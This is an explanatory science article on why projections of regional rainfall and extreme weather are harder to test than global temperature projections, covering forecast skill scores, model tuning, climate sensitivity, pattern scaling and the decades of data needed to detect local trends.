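# Why forecasts of regional climate and extreme weather are harder to check than forecasts of global temperature

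## What a climate projection says and how one is scored

Climate models are computer programs that simulate the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice, and the heat and water that move among them. Researchers use them to estimate how the climate will change as people add greenhouse gases to the air. The best-known result is the average surface temperature of the whole Earth. In 2024 it was 1.47 °C above its 1850–1900 level, according to *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025), a review of how well models match the record. The same models also calculate temperature, rain and wind region by region. Engineers, insurers and governments often need these local figures, such as the summer rainfall over one river basin in 2060 or the chance of a heatwave in one city, more than the global one. Many of the local questions concern extreme weather, meaning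 events that are rare for their place and season.

Scientists have published forecasts of global temperature since about 1970. Enough time has passed to score these against measured temperatures, but few local forecasts have been scored.

### What each kind of forecast depends on

A weather forecast starts from measurements of the current atmosphere. A computer then calculates how that state changes over a series of short time steps. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, small errors in the starting measurements grow with every step. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, put the practical limit of detailed weather prediction at about two weeks in its 2001 Working Group I report. Within that limit, a forecast depends on the starting state and very little else, so it does not require an estimate of future coal consumption.

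A seasonal forecast extends months ahead, too far to predict whether a particular day will be wet. But ocean surface temperatures change slowly, and a warm patch in the tropical Pacific can shift the odds of a wet season far away. The publisher Tudor Rose compares this to loaded dice, where a single throw is unpredictable but one face comes up too often over many throws. Seasonal forecasts, too, are conditional on a starting state, above all the state of the ocean.

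A climate projection depends on an assumed path of emissions, or of the forcing that follows from them (defined below). The IPCC glossary in *Annex VII* (2021) distinguishes projections from predictions on this basis, because the path rests on assumptions about economies and technology "that may or may not be realized". The starting state matters far less than the path. Modellers usually start a run in 1850 and let the simulated weather evolve freely, so El Niño years in the model do not match those in the real world. A projection for 2050 therefore describes the typical weather of the decades around 2050 if the world follows the assumed path.

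James Hansen's group at NASA published a well-known example in 1988. They ran one model with three emissions scenarios: Scenario A assumed relatively high emissions, Scenario B was the one they thought perhaps the most plausible, and Scenario C assumed drastic cuts. At most one could match actual emissions. Anyone who compared only Scenario A with measured temperatures would have blamed the model's physics for an error that came partly from a poor guess about emissions.

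### From forcing to warming

Forcing is a change in the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²), caused by greenhouse gases, aerosols (fine airborne particles), volcanoes or the sun. Doubling carbon dioxide, for example, produces a forcing of about 3.7 W/m².

Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the global warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide once temperatures settle. Transient climate response (TCR) is the global warming at the moment of doubling if carbon dioxide rises 1% a year. The doubling comes in year 70, because 1.01 to the 70th power is about 2. A model with an ECS of 3 °C might have warmed by only 1.8 °C at that point, because the deep ocean is still absorbing heat.

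A simple approximation links these quantities. Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017), in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, give it for a gradually rising forcing. With the feedback term written as a positive number, it reads

ΔT ≈ F / (κ + α)

where ΔT is the global warming, F is the forcing, κ is the heat that the deep ocean takes up per degree of warming, and α is the extra energy that the Earth loses to space per degree of warming. In models κ + α averages about 2 W/m² per degree. The forcing in 2003 was around 1.7 W/m², which gives 0.85 °C of warming. Put in the 3.7 W/m² of a doubling and the result is 1.85 °C, a typical TCR. Once the ocean has stopped taking up heat, κ drops out and the warming becomes 3.7/α, which is the ECS. Climate models have values of α from 0.6 to 1.8, so their ECS can lie anywhere from about 2 °C to about 6 °C, and the real value is itself uncertain.

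The forced response is the part of a climate change that is caused by forcing, such as the rise in global temperature over the past fifty years. Internal variability is the fluctuations that the climate system produces by itself, such as El Niño, a warming of the eastern tropical Pacific that returns every two to seven years. Volcanic eruptions are natural but count as a forcing. Thermometers record only the sum of the forced response and internal variability, and nobody can rerun the twentieth century to see which warm decades were due to internal variability.

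A modeller can rerun a simulated climate many times. An ensemble is a group of comparable model runs, such as fifty runs of one model with the same forcing and slightly different starting states. The average of the fifty approximates the model's forced response, and the scatter among them shows its internal variability. Researchers call many such runs of one model a large ensemble. Other ensembles combine different models, or vary the uncertain settings inside one model, so their spread also reflects some of the error in the modelling itself. The spread does not reveal errors that all the models share.

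The scatter is small for the planet as a whole. Runs that differ only in their starting states typically end a century with global warming within ±0.1 °C of one another, according to Hourdin and colleagues, compared with total warming of about 1 °C over the industrial era. The signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the forced response divided by the size of internal variability, is therefore roughly ten. Climate scientists usually say a signal has emerged once the ratio passes 1 or 2.

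### Scoring a year of rain forecasts

Weather forecasters developed most of the methods for scoring forecasts. The World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research teaches these methods with a made-up year of daily rain forecasts. The forecaster predicted rain on 120 days, and it rained on 82 of them. The other 245 days were forecast to be dry, but it rained on 23.

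That makes 304 correct forecasts out of 365, or 83%, but forecasting "dry" every day would have been right on 260 days, or 71%. A skill score measures a forecast's improvement over a simple rival like this one, as a share of the largest improvement possible: (304 − 260) / (365 − 260) = 0.42. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than the rival scores 0. The score depends heavily on the choice of rival. Against random guesses that predict rain as often as the forecasts did, the same year of forecasts scores 0.61.

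The forecaster can also give probabilities. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. A forecast is sharper when its interval is narrower or, for a yes-or-no event like rain, when its probabilities are further from the ordinary rate, towards 0% or 100%. The table compares three ways of issuing forecasts for the invented year to show the difference between calibration and sharpness. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), so lower is better. Skill is measured relative to the first row.

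| Forecast issued | Calibrated? | Sharpness | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% every day, the year's overall rate of rain | Yes | None | 0.205 | 0 |
| 68% on the 120 "rain" days, 9% on the 245 "dry" days | Yes | Moderate | 0.128 | 0.37 |
| 100% on the "rain" days, 0% on the "dry" days | No | Complete | 0.167 | 0.18 |

The 29% forecast is calibrated but nearly useless to anyone planning a picnic, while the forecast of certainties is more specific but wrong 61 times. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) propose that forecasters should aim for the sharpest forecasts that remain calibrated. They also show that calibration alone proves little. In a simulation of 10,000 forecasts, they compared an ideal forecaster, who knew the current state of the system, with one who always issued the same wide long-run range and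 two whose forecasts had deliberate flaws. A standard check for calibration could not distinguish the four. Similarly, a very wide range of possible changes in local rainfall can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a water manager.

Both properties describe sets of forecasts rather than single forecasts. In *Verification of Probability Forecasts*, a lecture for weather services, Ebert (2007) asked the audience whether an 80% chance of rain had been a good forecast if it then rained. The choices included "Don't know", which is the right answer when the only evidence is one day's weather.

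Climate scientists also use the skill score for projections. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compare each projection with a forecast of no change. Suppose a model projected warming of 0.17 °C per decade and the Earth warmed by 0.20 °C per decade. The projection was off by 0.03 and the no-change forecast by 0.20, so the skill is 1 − 0.03/0.20 = 0.85.

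Scoring a climate projection takes an extra step because the projection depends on an assumed path of forcing. Suppose a modeller in 1990 assumed that forcing would rise by 1.5 W/m² and projected 0.75 °C of warming, but forcing rose by only 1.0 W/m² and the Earth warmed by 0.5 °C. The projected warming was 50% too high. Dividing each warming by its forcing and multiplying by 3.7 W/m², the forcing from a doubling of CO₂, gives an "implied TCR" (transient climate response) of 1.85 °C for both the projection and the observations, so the physics was right and only the emissions guess was wrong. This correction assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, and it becomes unreliable when the assumed path was very different from the real one, as in Hansen's Scenario C, whose forcing stayed roughly flat after 2000.

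### Daily marks and a mark every few decades

A projection of a thirty-year trend can be scored only once, after the thirty years have passed, whereas a daily rain forecast can be scored 365 times a year for each city. A faulty part of a weather model therefore shows up within a season, and its developers can fix it and see whether the scores improve. Simpson and colleagues credit this rapid cycle for the clear gains in weather forecasting over recent decades.

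Scoring a projection sooner does not help much, because the forced change has to grow large enough to stand out from internal variability. When Hausfather and colleagues scored old projections of global temperature, they left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years of observations were too few to support many useful conclusions. Most of the projections they could score did well, but almost all the models behind them were obsolete by then. A good score for a 1988 model supports the basic physics that its successors inherited, but is much weaker evidence for a cloud scheme added in 2019.

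Because so few projections have been scored, climate modellers have relied more on checking single processes, such as how clouds form or how the ocean mixes heat downwards. These checks are sensible, but a model can simulate many processes reasonably well and still get the overall result wrong.

### Why a hindcast is the weaker test

Modellers can test a model without waiting for the future by running a hindcast, a simulation of a period whose outcome is already known. For example, they can feed in the recorded greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions since 1850 and compare the simulated twentieth century with the real one. Weather services use hindcasts too. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts computes several of its published scores from re-forecasts of past dates, according to its *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*.

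The rain table has the same flaw. Its second row scores well partly because the 68% and the 9% come from the same year's results used to score it. A fair test would use those percentages as forecasts for the following year.

Global climate models divide the world into grid cells typically 25 to 300 km wide, and most clouds are far smaller than that. Modellers therefore represent clouds with approximate formulas, and observations give only rough values for some of the settings, such as how fast ice crystals fall. Tuning means adjusting these settings until the simulated climate resembles the real one. It is hard to avoid, because a 5% change in the cooling effect of clouds is enough to cause an error of 1 W/m² in the global energy balance, which shifts a model's average temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. In a 2014 survey of 23 modelling centres by Hourdin and colleagues, 22 said that they tuned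 their models.

Their respondents disagreed about whether to tune models to match the warming of the twentieth century. About 35% rated it very important or decisive in developing their model, and 30% did not consider it at all. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg has been unusually open about tuning this way. An intermediate version of its model had a climate sensitivity of around 7 °C, which the team thought was too high to reproduce the recorded warming. They reworked the model, and *Developments in the MPI-M Earth System Model version 1.2* gives the final sensitivity as 2.77 °C. In *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) acknowledge that modellers know the desired result in advance, so a match with the historical record cannot count as a purely empirical finding.

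A model can also match past warming because two of its errors cancel. Suppose one model has a forcing to date of 1.7 W/m² and κ + α = 2.0, while in another, aerosols cool too strongly, so the forcing is only 1.2 W/m², but κ + α = 1.4. Both show about 0.85 °C of past warming, so a hindcast can't distinguish them. If greenhouse gases later raise the forcing to 5 W/m² in both, the first model warms by 2.5 °C and the second by 3.6 °C. In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found something like this pattern among the models of the time, with high sensitivity tending to go with low forcing. The pattern was less clear in the next generation of models, and researchers have offered other explanations for it.

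Some modellers defend tuning to the record because it is valuable evidence about the climate that a developer should use. That is reasonable, but the same evidence cannot then serve as an independent test. A projection published before the event avoids this problem, since nobody in 1988, for example, could tune a model to the temperatures of 2010.

Tuning probably weakens local hindcasts as tests of a model less than global ones, because modelers most often tune to global averages. Some regional errors persist despite tuning, such as a false double band of tropical rain in the Pacific that appears in many models. But a hindcast of rainfall in one valley still has to be compared with a single short, noisy record.

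The global and local forecasts come from the same run of the same model. A researcher averages the temperature of every grid cell to get the global forecast and reads off a few cells to get the local one. Researchers have repeatedly compared projections of the global average with later observations, and the models have mostly done well. For the few cells over a particular valley, the user usually has a projected change in rainfall and a wide range around it, but no score showing how accurate earlier projections for that valley were.

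## How uncertainty grows from climate sensitivity to local rainfall

The range of projected rainfall for a single valley is wide because each step in a chain of calculations adds some uncertainty. A modeller assumes a path of emissions, then estimates the forcing, the global warming, how that warming varies by region, the local rainfall, and finally the rare storms that cause floods. Much of the uncertainty in local temperature comes from the early, global steps, while nearly all of the uncertainty in local rainfall usually comes from later ones.

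### From emissions to global warming

Emissions are the largest source of uncertainty in global temperature 50 or 100 years from now (Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues, 2022, *Climate simulations*). A projection removes this uncertainty by assuming an emissions path, but a wide range of outcomes remains. Hausfather (2026, *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk*) writes that the world will warm by about 2.9 °C by 2100 if current policies continue. The same policies could also lead to 4 °C, he writes, because land and oceans may absorb carbon dioxide less well as the planet warms, and the climate may be more sensitive than the central estimate. Human activity had caused 1.37 °C of warming by 2025 (University of Leeds, *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster*).

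The next step is to calculate forcing from the amounts of gases and particles in the air, which scientists understand well for carbon dioxide and much less well for aerosols. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, estimate that doubling carbon dioxide causes a forcing of 3.93 W/m², give or take 0.47. (The 3.7 used so far is an older estimate.) They estimate that greenhouse gases added 3.84 W/m² between 1750 and 2019, with a 90% range of 3.46 to 4.22, and that aerosols took away about 1.1 W/m², with a range of 0.4 to 1.7. The aerosol range is wide mostly because scientists are unsure how much the extra particles change clouds.

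The total forcing could therefore be anywhere from 1.96 to 3.48 W/m², so past warming alone cannot settle how sensitive the climate is.

Forster and colleagues combined the record of past warming with studies of individual climate processes and evidence from ancient climates. Their best estimate of equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is 3 °C. The likely range, 2.5 to 4 °C, has about a two-in-three chance of containing the true value. The very likely range, 2 to 5 °C, has a 90% chance. For the transient climate response (TCR), the best estimate is 1.8 °C, the likely range is 1.4 to 2.2 °C and the very likely range is 1.2 to 2.4 °C.

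High values of ECS are hard to rule out because ECS is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide divided by α, the extra energy lost to space per degree of warming. Forster and colleagues used studies of individual processes alone to estimate α at 1.16 W/m² per degree, with a range of 0.51 to 1.81. Dividing the forcing of 3.93 W/m² by these values gives an ECS of 3.4 °C with a range of 2.2 to 7.7 °C, which has a long upper tail even though the range for α is symmetrical. Clouds contribute the most to the uncertainty in α. Other lines of evidence lower the upper end of the ECS range to about 5 °C, though the IPCC has only medium confidence in that limit.

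### Models that ran too hot

Modelling centres run the same experiments for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) so that researchers can compare and average the results. In earlier rounds, the IPCC mostly gave every model equal weight. That worked reasonably well until CMIP6, the sixth round, when a large group of models warmed too much. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues called this the "hot model" problem. In Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), they reported that 18% of CMIP6 models have an equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) above 5 °C, and that 27% are more sensitive than any model in the previous round.

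The hot models are often good in other ways. Forster and colleagues trace the high sensitivity of some of them to changes that developers made to clouds outside the tropics to better match satellite observations. These changes made the models' projections of the future less plausible. Some of these models also match recent warming and ancient climates less well than models with moderate sensitivity.

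The IPCC corrected for the hot models by judging all the models against past warming. Depending on the scenario, its projections of global temperature in 2100 are 0.2 to 0.7 °C lower than the unadjusted average of the models. But it published corrected figures only for global temperature and sea level. A researcher who needs projections of rainfall in one river basin, or of the hottest day of the year in one city, has to use uncorrected model output.

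Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues suggest leaving out models with a transient climate response (TCR) outside 1.4 to 2.2 °C, which removes about 40% of them. Another option is to compare models at the same level of global warming, say 2 °C, whatever year each one reaches it. Both methods get the global temperature right, but they help little with quantities that hardly depend on a model's sensitivity. For example, future drought risk in south-western North America is highly uncertain but largely unrelated to sensitivity, according to Carbon Brief.

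Scientists still disagree about how many of the hot models are too hot. The usual test is to plot models' TCR against their past warming, fit a line, and read off the TCR that matches observed warming. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, used temperatures up to 2024 and found a TCR of 1.81 °C, with a very likely range of 1.28 to 2.33 °C, almost the same as the IPCC's range.

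Their list of models shows why the range is still so wide. The British model UKESM1-0-LL, with a TCR of 2.79 °C, warmed by 1.44 °C between 1975 and 2024, while NASA's GISS-E2-1-G, with a TCR of 1.80 °C, warmed by 0.77 °C. Both lie close to the line. But EC-Earth3-Veg, with a TCR of 2.62 °C, warmed by only 0.96 °C, less than the 1.02 °C in ACCESS-ESM1-5, which has a TCR of 1.95 °C.

Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, argue that such tests give estimates that are too low. They think internal variability has held back recent warming, partly through cool water in the eastern tropical Pacific, where models simulate warming. They removed an estimate of this effect from the temperature record. They ran a second test on satellite measurements from 2001 to 2024 of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it emits.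 Their revised range for TCR is 1.9 to 2.6 °C. CICERO's *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (2025) likewise reports that models with low sensitivity do not match the satellite measurements.

Twenty-four years is a short record, and both tests fail if all the models share an error in the quantity being compared. The new work probably isn't enough to replace the IPCC's range, but the case for discarding every hot model is weaker than it was in 2022. For a fixed path of forcing, moving the centre of the range from 1.8 to about 2.25 °C would raise the expected warming by a quarter.

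### Why rainfall rises more slowly than water vapour

Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. *Water vapor and the dynamics of climate changes* (2009), a review of this physics, reports that in climate models the actual amount of vapour rises by 7.5% per degree, but global rainfall by only 2–3%.

The limit on rainfall comes from energy. When vapour condenses it releases heat, about 2.5 million joules per kilogram of water, and the atmosphere has to lose that heat again, mainly by radiating it away. Averaged over the globe and over a year, the two roughly balance:

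L × P ≈ Q

where P is rainfall, L is the heat released per kilogram and Q is the net heat that the atmosphere loses by radiation. Jeevanjee and Romps (2017), in *Invariant Radiative Cooling and Mean Precipitation Change*, simulated a patch of warm tropical ocean in which Q was 104 W/m². That much cooling allows about 3.6 mm of rain a day. With one degree of warming Q rose by about 3 W/m², so rainfall could rise by 3/104, or about 3%, however much extra vapour the air held.

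They also explain why Q rises so little. In their simulations, air at a given temperature radiates about the same amount of heat regardless of the surface temperature. Warming the surface barely changes how fast the existing layers cool, but it adds a new, warm layer at the bottom. The temperature falls by roughly 100 °C from the surface to the top of the troposphere, so one degree of warming extends this range by about 1%. The warmest layers cool about three times as fast as the average layer, so total cooling increases by about 3%.

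This reasoning worked for surface temperatures of about 17 to 37 °C. When Jeevanjee and Romps checked global climate models, the rule held in the middle and upper troposphere but broke down near the surface, where low clouds interfere. The reasoning explains why the increase is a few per cent rather than 10% or zero, but it can't give the exact figure for the real Earth.

Carbon dioxide also reduces rainfall slightly before any warming happens, because it slows the atmosphere's loss of heat. *Water Cycle Changes* (Douville, Raghavan and colleagues), another chapter of the same IPCC report, puts the increase in global rainfall at 1–3% per degree of warming with this direct effect included.

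The heaviest rain increases by about 7% per degree of warming, because a storm draws in moist air from a wide area and can rain out the extra vapour within hours. Total rainfall grows more slowly, so it has to rain less often. If the average wet day brings 7% more rain and the yearly total rises by 2.5%, the number of wet days must fall by about 4%. *Scaling of Rainfall Intensity and Frequency with Rising Temperatures* (2026) reports fewer wet days, with more rain on each, in a global rainfall dataset.

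### When the winds change

The energy limit applies to the planet as a whole, but a single region can get much more or much less rain than before because winds bring in vapour from elsewhere. Climate scientists therefore split a regional change into a thermodynamic part, caused by warmer, moister air with the winds held the same, and a dynamic part, caused by shifts in winds, storm tracks and pressure patterns.

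Suppose a region's rainfall is proportional to the moisture in the air multiplied by the amount of air that the winds bring in. With 2 °C of warming, the moisture rises by about 14% (1.07 × 1.07 = 1.145). Rainfall also rises by 14% if the winds stay the same, and by 9% if the inflow of air weakens by 5%, but it falls by 8% if the inflow weakens by 20%. Rainfall decreases once the inflow weakens by more than about 13%, so a fairly modest error in the projected winds can make a forecast show an increase in rainfall when the region will get drier, or the reverse.

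The thermodynamic part is better understood because the 7% comes from basic physics, and models and measurements broadly agree on it. Projections of winds are less certain. Shaw, Arblaster and colleagues (2024), in *Detected climate change signals in atmospheric circulation*, attribute this to large internal variability, loose constraints from theory, and influences that often oppose one another. Arctic warming, for example, reduces the temperature contrast between pole and tropics near the ground, while warming high above the tropics increases the contrast higher up. Cooling by aerosols also opposes warming by greenhouse gases. The net change can be a small difference between large effects, so models that get each effect slightly wrong can disagree about the direction of the change.

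Climate models project higher air pressure over the Mediterranean in winter, and with it less rain. Shaw and colleagues describe research that links the higher pressure to the sea warming more slowly than the land around it, and to an eastward shift of the large, nearly stationary waves in the winds. That shift also adds to the uncertainty in western North America. To project Mediterranean rainfall, a model has to get both the waves and the local contrast between land and sea about right.

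As the planet warms, moister air strengthens monsoon rain, but a slower tropical circulation offsets part of the increase. Douville and colleagues have medium confidence that summer monsoon rain will increase in South, South East and East Asia and decrease in North America. For the South American and Australian monsoons, they have low confidence even in whether rain will increase or decrease.

The simple rule that wet places will get wetter and dry places drier works fairly well over the oceans but often fails over land. Land warms faster than the sea, so the sea does not supply enough vapour to keep the air over land as humid as before.

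Doblas-Reyes, Sörensson and colleagues conclude in *Linking Global to Regional Climate Change*, another chapter of the IPCC report, that regional mechanisms can change the size of a region's temperature response, and both the size and the direction of its rainfall response. They also warn against relying on the average and spread of the models where the models project opposite changes. If half the models project 15% more rain and half project 15% less, the average is no change, which none of them projects.

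### Pattern scaling and the uncertainty it passes on

Pattern scaling is a shortcut that puts the regional steps into one number for each place:

local change = b × global warming

To find b, a researcher plots a model's local change against its global warming and takes the slope of the best-fitting line. A place with b = 1.5 for temperature warms by 1.5 °C for each degree of global warming. *Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics* (2024) describes this calculation for grid cells as small as one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. The method dates to a 1990 study by Benjamin Santer and others. It works well for temperature. CMIP6 models show much the same warming pattern under different emissions paths, according to *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025). Other quantities, such as rainfall, follow a straight line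 less closely.

The formula shows how much of the local uncertainty comes from global warming and how much from b. If the two are independent, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of their product is

Var = b² × s(T)² + T² × s(b)² + s(T)² × s(b)²

where T and b are the central estimates of global warming and the local slope, and s(T) and s(b) are their standard deviations.

In an invented example, the world warms by 2.0 °C with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, or about 20%, which is similar to the uncertainty in the IPCC's TCR. In one valley, rainfall changes by b = 2% per degree of global warming, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points per degree because the models disagree about the winds. The three variance terms are 0.64 from the global warming, 64 from b and 2.56 from the two combined. They sum to 67.2, so the standard deviation of the rainfall change is 8.2%.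 For the valley's temperature, b is 1.5 °C per degree with a standard deviation of 0.2. The same terms are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.006, which give a standard deviation of 0.73 °C.

| | Rainfall | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Expected change | +4% | +3.0 °C |
| Standard deviation | 8.2% | 0.73 °C |
| Standard deviation if global warming were known exactly | 8.0% | 0.40 °C |
| Standard deviation if b were known exactly | 0.8% | 0.60 °C |

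Knowing exactly how much the globe will warm would remove almost half of the uncertainty in the valley's temperature but barely change the uncertainty in its rainfall. Knowing b better would greatly narrow the rainfall range, but that requires working out how the winds will change.

Forecasting global temperature more accurately does not reduce the chance of getting the sign of the valley's rainfall change wrong. If b, the change in rainfall per degree of warming, follows a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, there is a 31% chance that it is negative. Since the world is warming, a negative b means less rain whether the warming is 1.5 or 3 °C, so the chance that the valley dries is 31% in either case.

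The good record of global projections is therefore weak evidence that local rainfall projections are accurate. That record tests projections of T, which accounts for a small part of the uncertainty in the valley's rainfall. The argument over TCR also hardly matters for rainfall there, though it matters a great deal for heatwave projections.

The example treats b and global warming as unrelated, although models that warm more may also tend to have different winds. It also covers only the forced response, since pattern scaling leaves out internal variability, which would widen both ranges. Real shares differ by region and decade, and researchers have measured them with large ensembles.

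### Where pattern scaling fails

The warming pattern stays fixed only under certain conditions, which *Origin and Limits of Invariant Warming Patterns in Climate Models* (2024) derives from the energy balance of each place. The forcing has to grow exponentially and keep the same geographical pattern, and the feedbacks and the movement of heat have to respond proportionally. Rising carbon dioxide comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. The errors from assuming a fixed pattern are largest after an abrupt change in forcing and in "overshoot" scenarios, where the forcing peaks and then falls. Some parts of the climate system respond faster than others, so a world cooling back to 2 °C has a different pattern from one warming to 2 °C for the first time.

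Aerosols make it harder to estimate local rainfall from global temperature because they stay near the places that emit them, and those places change over time. From the 1970s to the 1980s, sulphate pollution cooled the Northern Hemisphere more than the Southern. Douville and colleagues conclude with high confidence that this pushed the tropical rain belt south and contributed to the drought in the Sahel. A researcher who fitted Sahel rainfall against global temperature over those decades would attribute to global temperature a change caused by the uneven cooling.

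Aerosols also affect how much global rainfall changes per degree. In idealized simulations cited by Douville and colleagues, global rainfall changes by about 1.4% per degree when greenhouse gases cause the warming, and by about 2.8% per degree when sulphate causes the cooling. Suppose greenhouse gases have warmed the world by 1.5 °C and sulphate has cooled it by 0.5 °C, which is close to the IPCC's estimates for the present. The greenhouse gases would have raised rainfall by 2.1% and the sulphate would have lowered it by 1.4%, for a net increase of 0.7% with 1 °C of warming. If countries then eliminated all the sulphate, the world would warm by another 0.5 °C and rainfall would rise by another 1.4%, which is 2.8% per degree, or four times the rate estimated from past warming.

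Rainfall also depends on how fast carbon dioxide rises. If the rise is fast, global rainfall first falls and then recovers as the planet warms, as *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (2024) explains. The same global temperature can therefore come with different amounts of rain.

Winds can also shift for reasons other than global temperature. The loss of ozone over Antarctica moved the southern jet stream towards the pole in summer, and the recovery of ozone since the 2000s has worked against the effect of greenhouse gases. Even when warming drives the shift, local rainfall may not change in proportion to global temperature. If a storm track moves slowly across a region, the region gets wetter as the track arrives and drier once it has passed.

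Pattern scaling does surprisingly well on moderately heavy rain. In *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, it reproduced one climate model's maps of average and 90th-percentile rainfall better than the neural network ClimaX, although ClimaX did better on the global averages. But floods usually come from much rarer rain, for which the slope for average rainfall can be badly wrong. Douville and colleagues expect extreme rain to increase in almost all regions, even where the seasonal average falls.

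Small differences in how much rainfall increases per degree of warming also cause large differences in how often rare events occur. Suppose the wettest day of the year in some town most often brings about 50 mm of rain, and that these yearly maxima follow the Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for such data, with a scale of 10 mm. A day with at least 96 mm then comes about once in 100 years. If the world warms by 2 °C and every maximum grows by 7% per degree, such a day comes about once in 30 years. If local winds weaken the storms and the increase is only 4% per degree, it comes about once in 49 years, and at 10% per degree, about once in 19 years. An engineer designing a storm drain for the town needs to know which rate of increase is right, but that depends mostly on the winds, the least certain part of the projection.

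## How much data a test of a forecast needs

An engineer could, in principle, find out how fast heavy rain will increase by continuing to measure it. How long that takes depends on the size of the change and how much the weather varies from year to year. A trend in global temperature can be detected in a couple of decades, but a trend in one river basin's rainfall usually takes longer than an engineer's career to detect, and often more than a century.

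### How long a trend takes to show

Take a record with one value per year for n years and fit a straight line to it. The slope of the line will differ from the true trend b, because each year's weather pushes that year's value up or down. Let s be the standard deviation of this noise, and assume that one year's noise has nothing to do with the next. The standard error of the slope, which is its typical distance from the true trend, is s divided by the square root of Σ(t − t̄)², the sum of the squared distances of the years from the middle year. For n consecutive years that sum is almost exactly n³/12, so

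standard error ≈ s × √12 / n^1.5

Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, turned this into a waiting time. They count a trend as detected when the fitted slope is more than 2 standard errors from zero, which happens only about 5% of the time if there is no trend. They also ask for a 90% chance of detecting a trend that does exist. In one record out of ten the fitted slope falls at least 1.3 standard errors short of the true trend, so the true trend has to be 2 + 1.3 = 3.3 standard errors. Putting b = 3.3 standard errors and solving for n gives

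n = (3.3 × √12 × s / b)^(2/3)

Their own version is for monthly data, and there the √12 cancels out because each year supplies twelve values.

For global temperature, reasonable round numbers are noise of 0.1 °C and a trend of 0.02 °C a year. The ratio of noise to trend, s/b, is then 5, and a test needs about 15 years of data. For a region's rainfall, noise of 15% of the yearly total and a trend of 0.1% a year are plausible. The ratio is then 150, and a test needs about 143 years of data. If the rainfall trend is twice as large, a test needs about 90 years.

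Ziegler, Maurer and colleagues (2005), in *Detection time for plausible changes in annual precipitation, evapotranspiration, and streamflow*, made the same calculation for three large basins within the Mississippi basin. They took the noise from rainfall measured between 1950 and 1999, and the trends from one climate model's simulation of the twenty-first century under high emissions.

| Yearly quantity | Noise | Trend per year | Years to detect |
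|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature (round numbers) | 0.1 °C | 0.02 °C | 15 |
| Regional rainfall (round numbers) | 15% | 0.1% | 143 |
| Regional rainfall, stronger trend | 15% | 0.2% | 90 |
| Rainfall, Missouri basin | 13% | 0.19% | 82 |
| Rainfall, Ohio basin | 11% | 0.07% | 154 |
| Rainfall, Upper Mississippi basin | 14% | 0.07% | 163 |

Trends in river flow would take even longer to detect, at 143, 245 and 353 years, because flow varies much more than rain does. Evaporation from soil and plants varies by only 4–6% from year to year, and its trend would be detectable after about 46 years in all three basins. These figures depend on one model's trends, and a smaller trend would take longer to detect. Wilby and Wigley (2006), in *When and where might climate change be detectable in UK river flows?*, studied 15 British river basins with records going back to the 1860s and concluded that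 the expected trends in summer flow would seldom be detectable by the 2020s.

The formula can also give the smallest trend that is likely to be detected in a record of a given length. With 50 years of rainfall data and noise of 15%, a test has a 90% chance of detecting a trend only if it is at least 0.49% a year, or 24% over the record. If a basin lost a tenth of its rain in that time, the usual test would probably not detect it. *To know what we cannot know*, a 2011 study of yearly rainfall over the world's land, maps the smallest trends that such tests can detect. This minimum is largest in the tropics and, as a share of average rainfall, is also high in dry regions. So a statistically insignificant rainfall trend is very weak evidence that rainfall is not changing.

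Detecting a trend shows only that it isn't zero. To choose between two forecasts that both include a trend, b must be the difference between their trends. Distinguishing global warming of 0.02 °C a year from 0.03 °C takes about 24 years. Distinguishing a 0.1% yearly increase in rainfall from a 0.2% increase takes 143 years, as long as distinguishing the 0.1% increase from no change.

### Short records that seem to show a trend

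Researchers sometimes test shorter records, and some of these tests give significant results. In a 15-year rainfall record with 15% noise, the standard error of the slope is 0.9% a year, so the fitted slope has to reach 1.8% a year to be significant. If the true trend is 0.1% a year, any significant result will be at least 18 times the true trend or have the wrong sign.

*ENSO-linked redistribution of post-monsoon tropical cyclone energy* (2026) found that short records of real storms can misrepresent the long-term trend. It tracks accumulated cyclone energy, which combines the strength and duration of storms, in the seas on either side of India. In the Arabian Sea, the energy rose significantly over the 44 years from 1982 to 2025, but none of the thirty 15-year windows has a significant trend, and 40% slope downwards. A few windows of other lengths, between 12 and 19 years, do have significant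 trends, but these are 9 to 34 times the long-term trend because the windows include the extreme seasons of 2015 and 2019. In the Bay of Bengal, the full record has no significant trend, yet three of the 15-year windows have significant declines.

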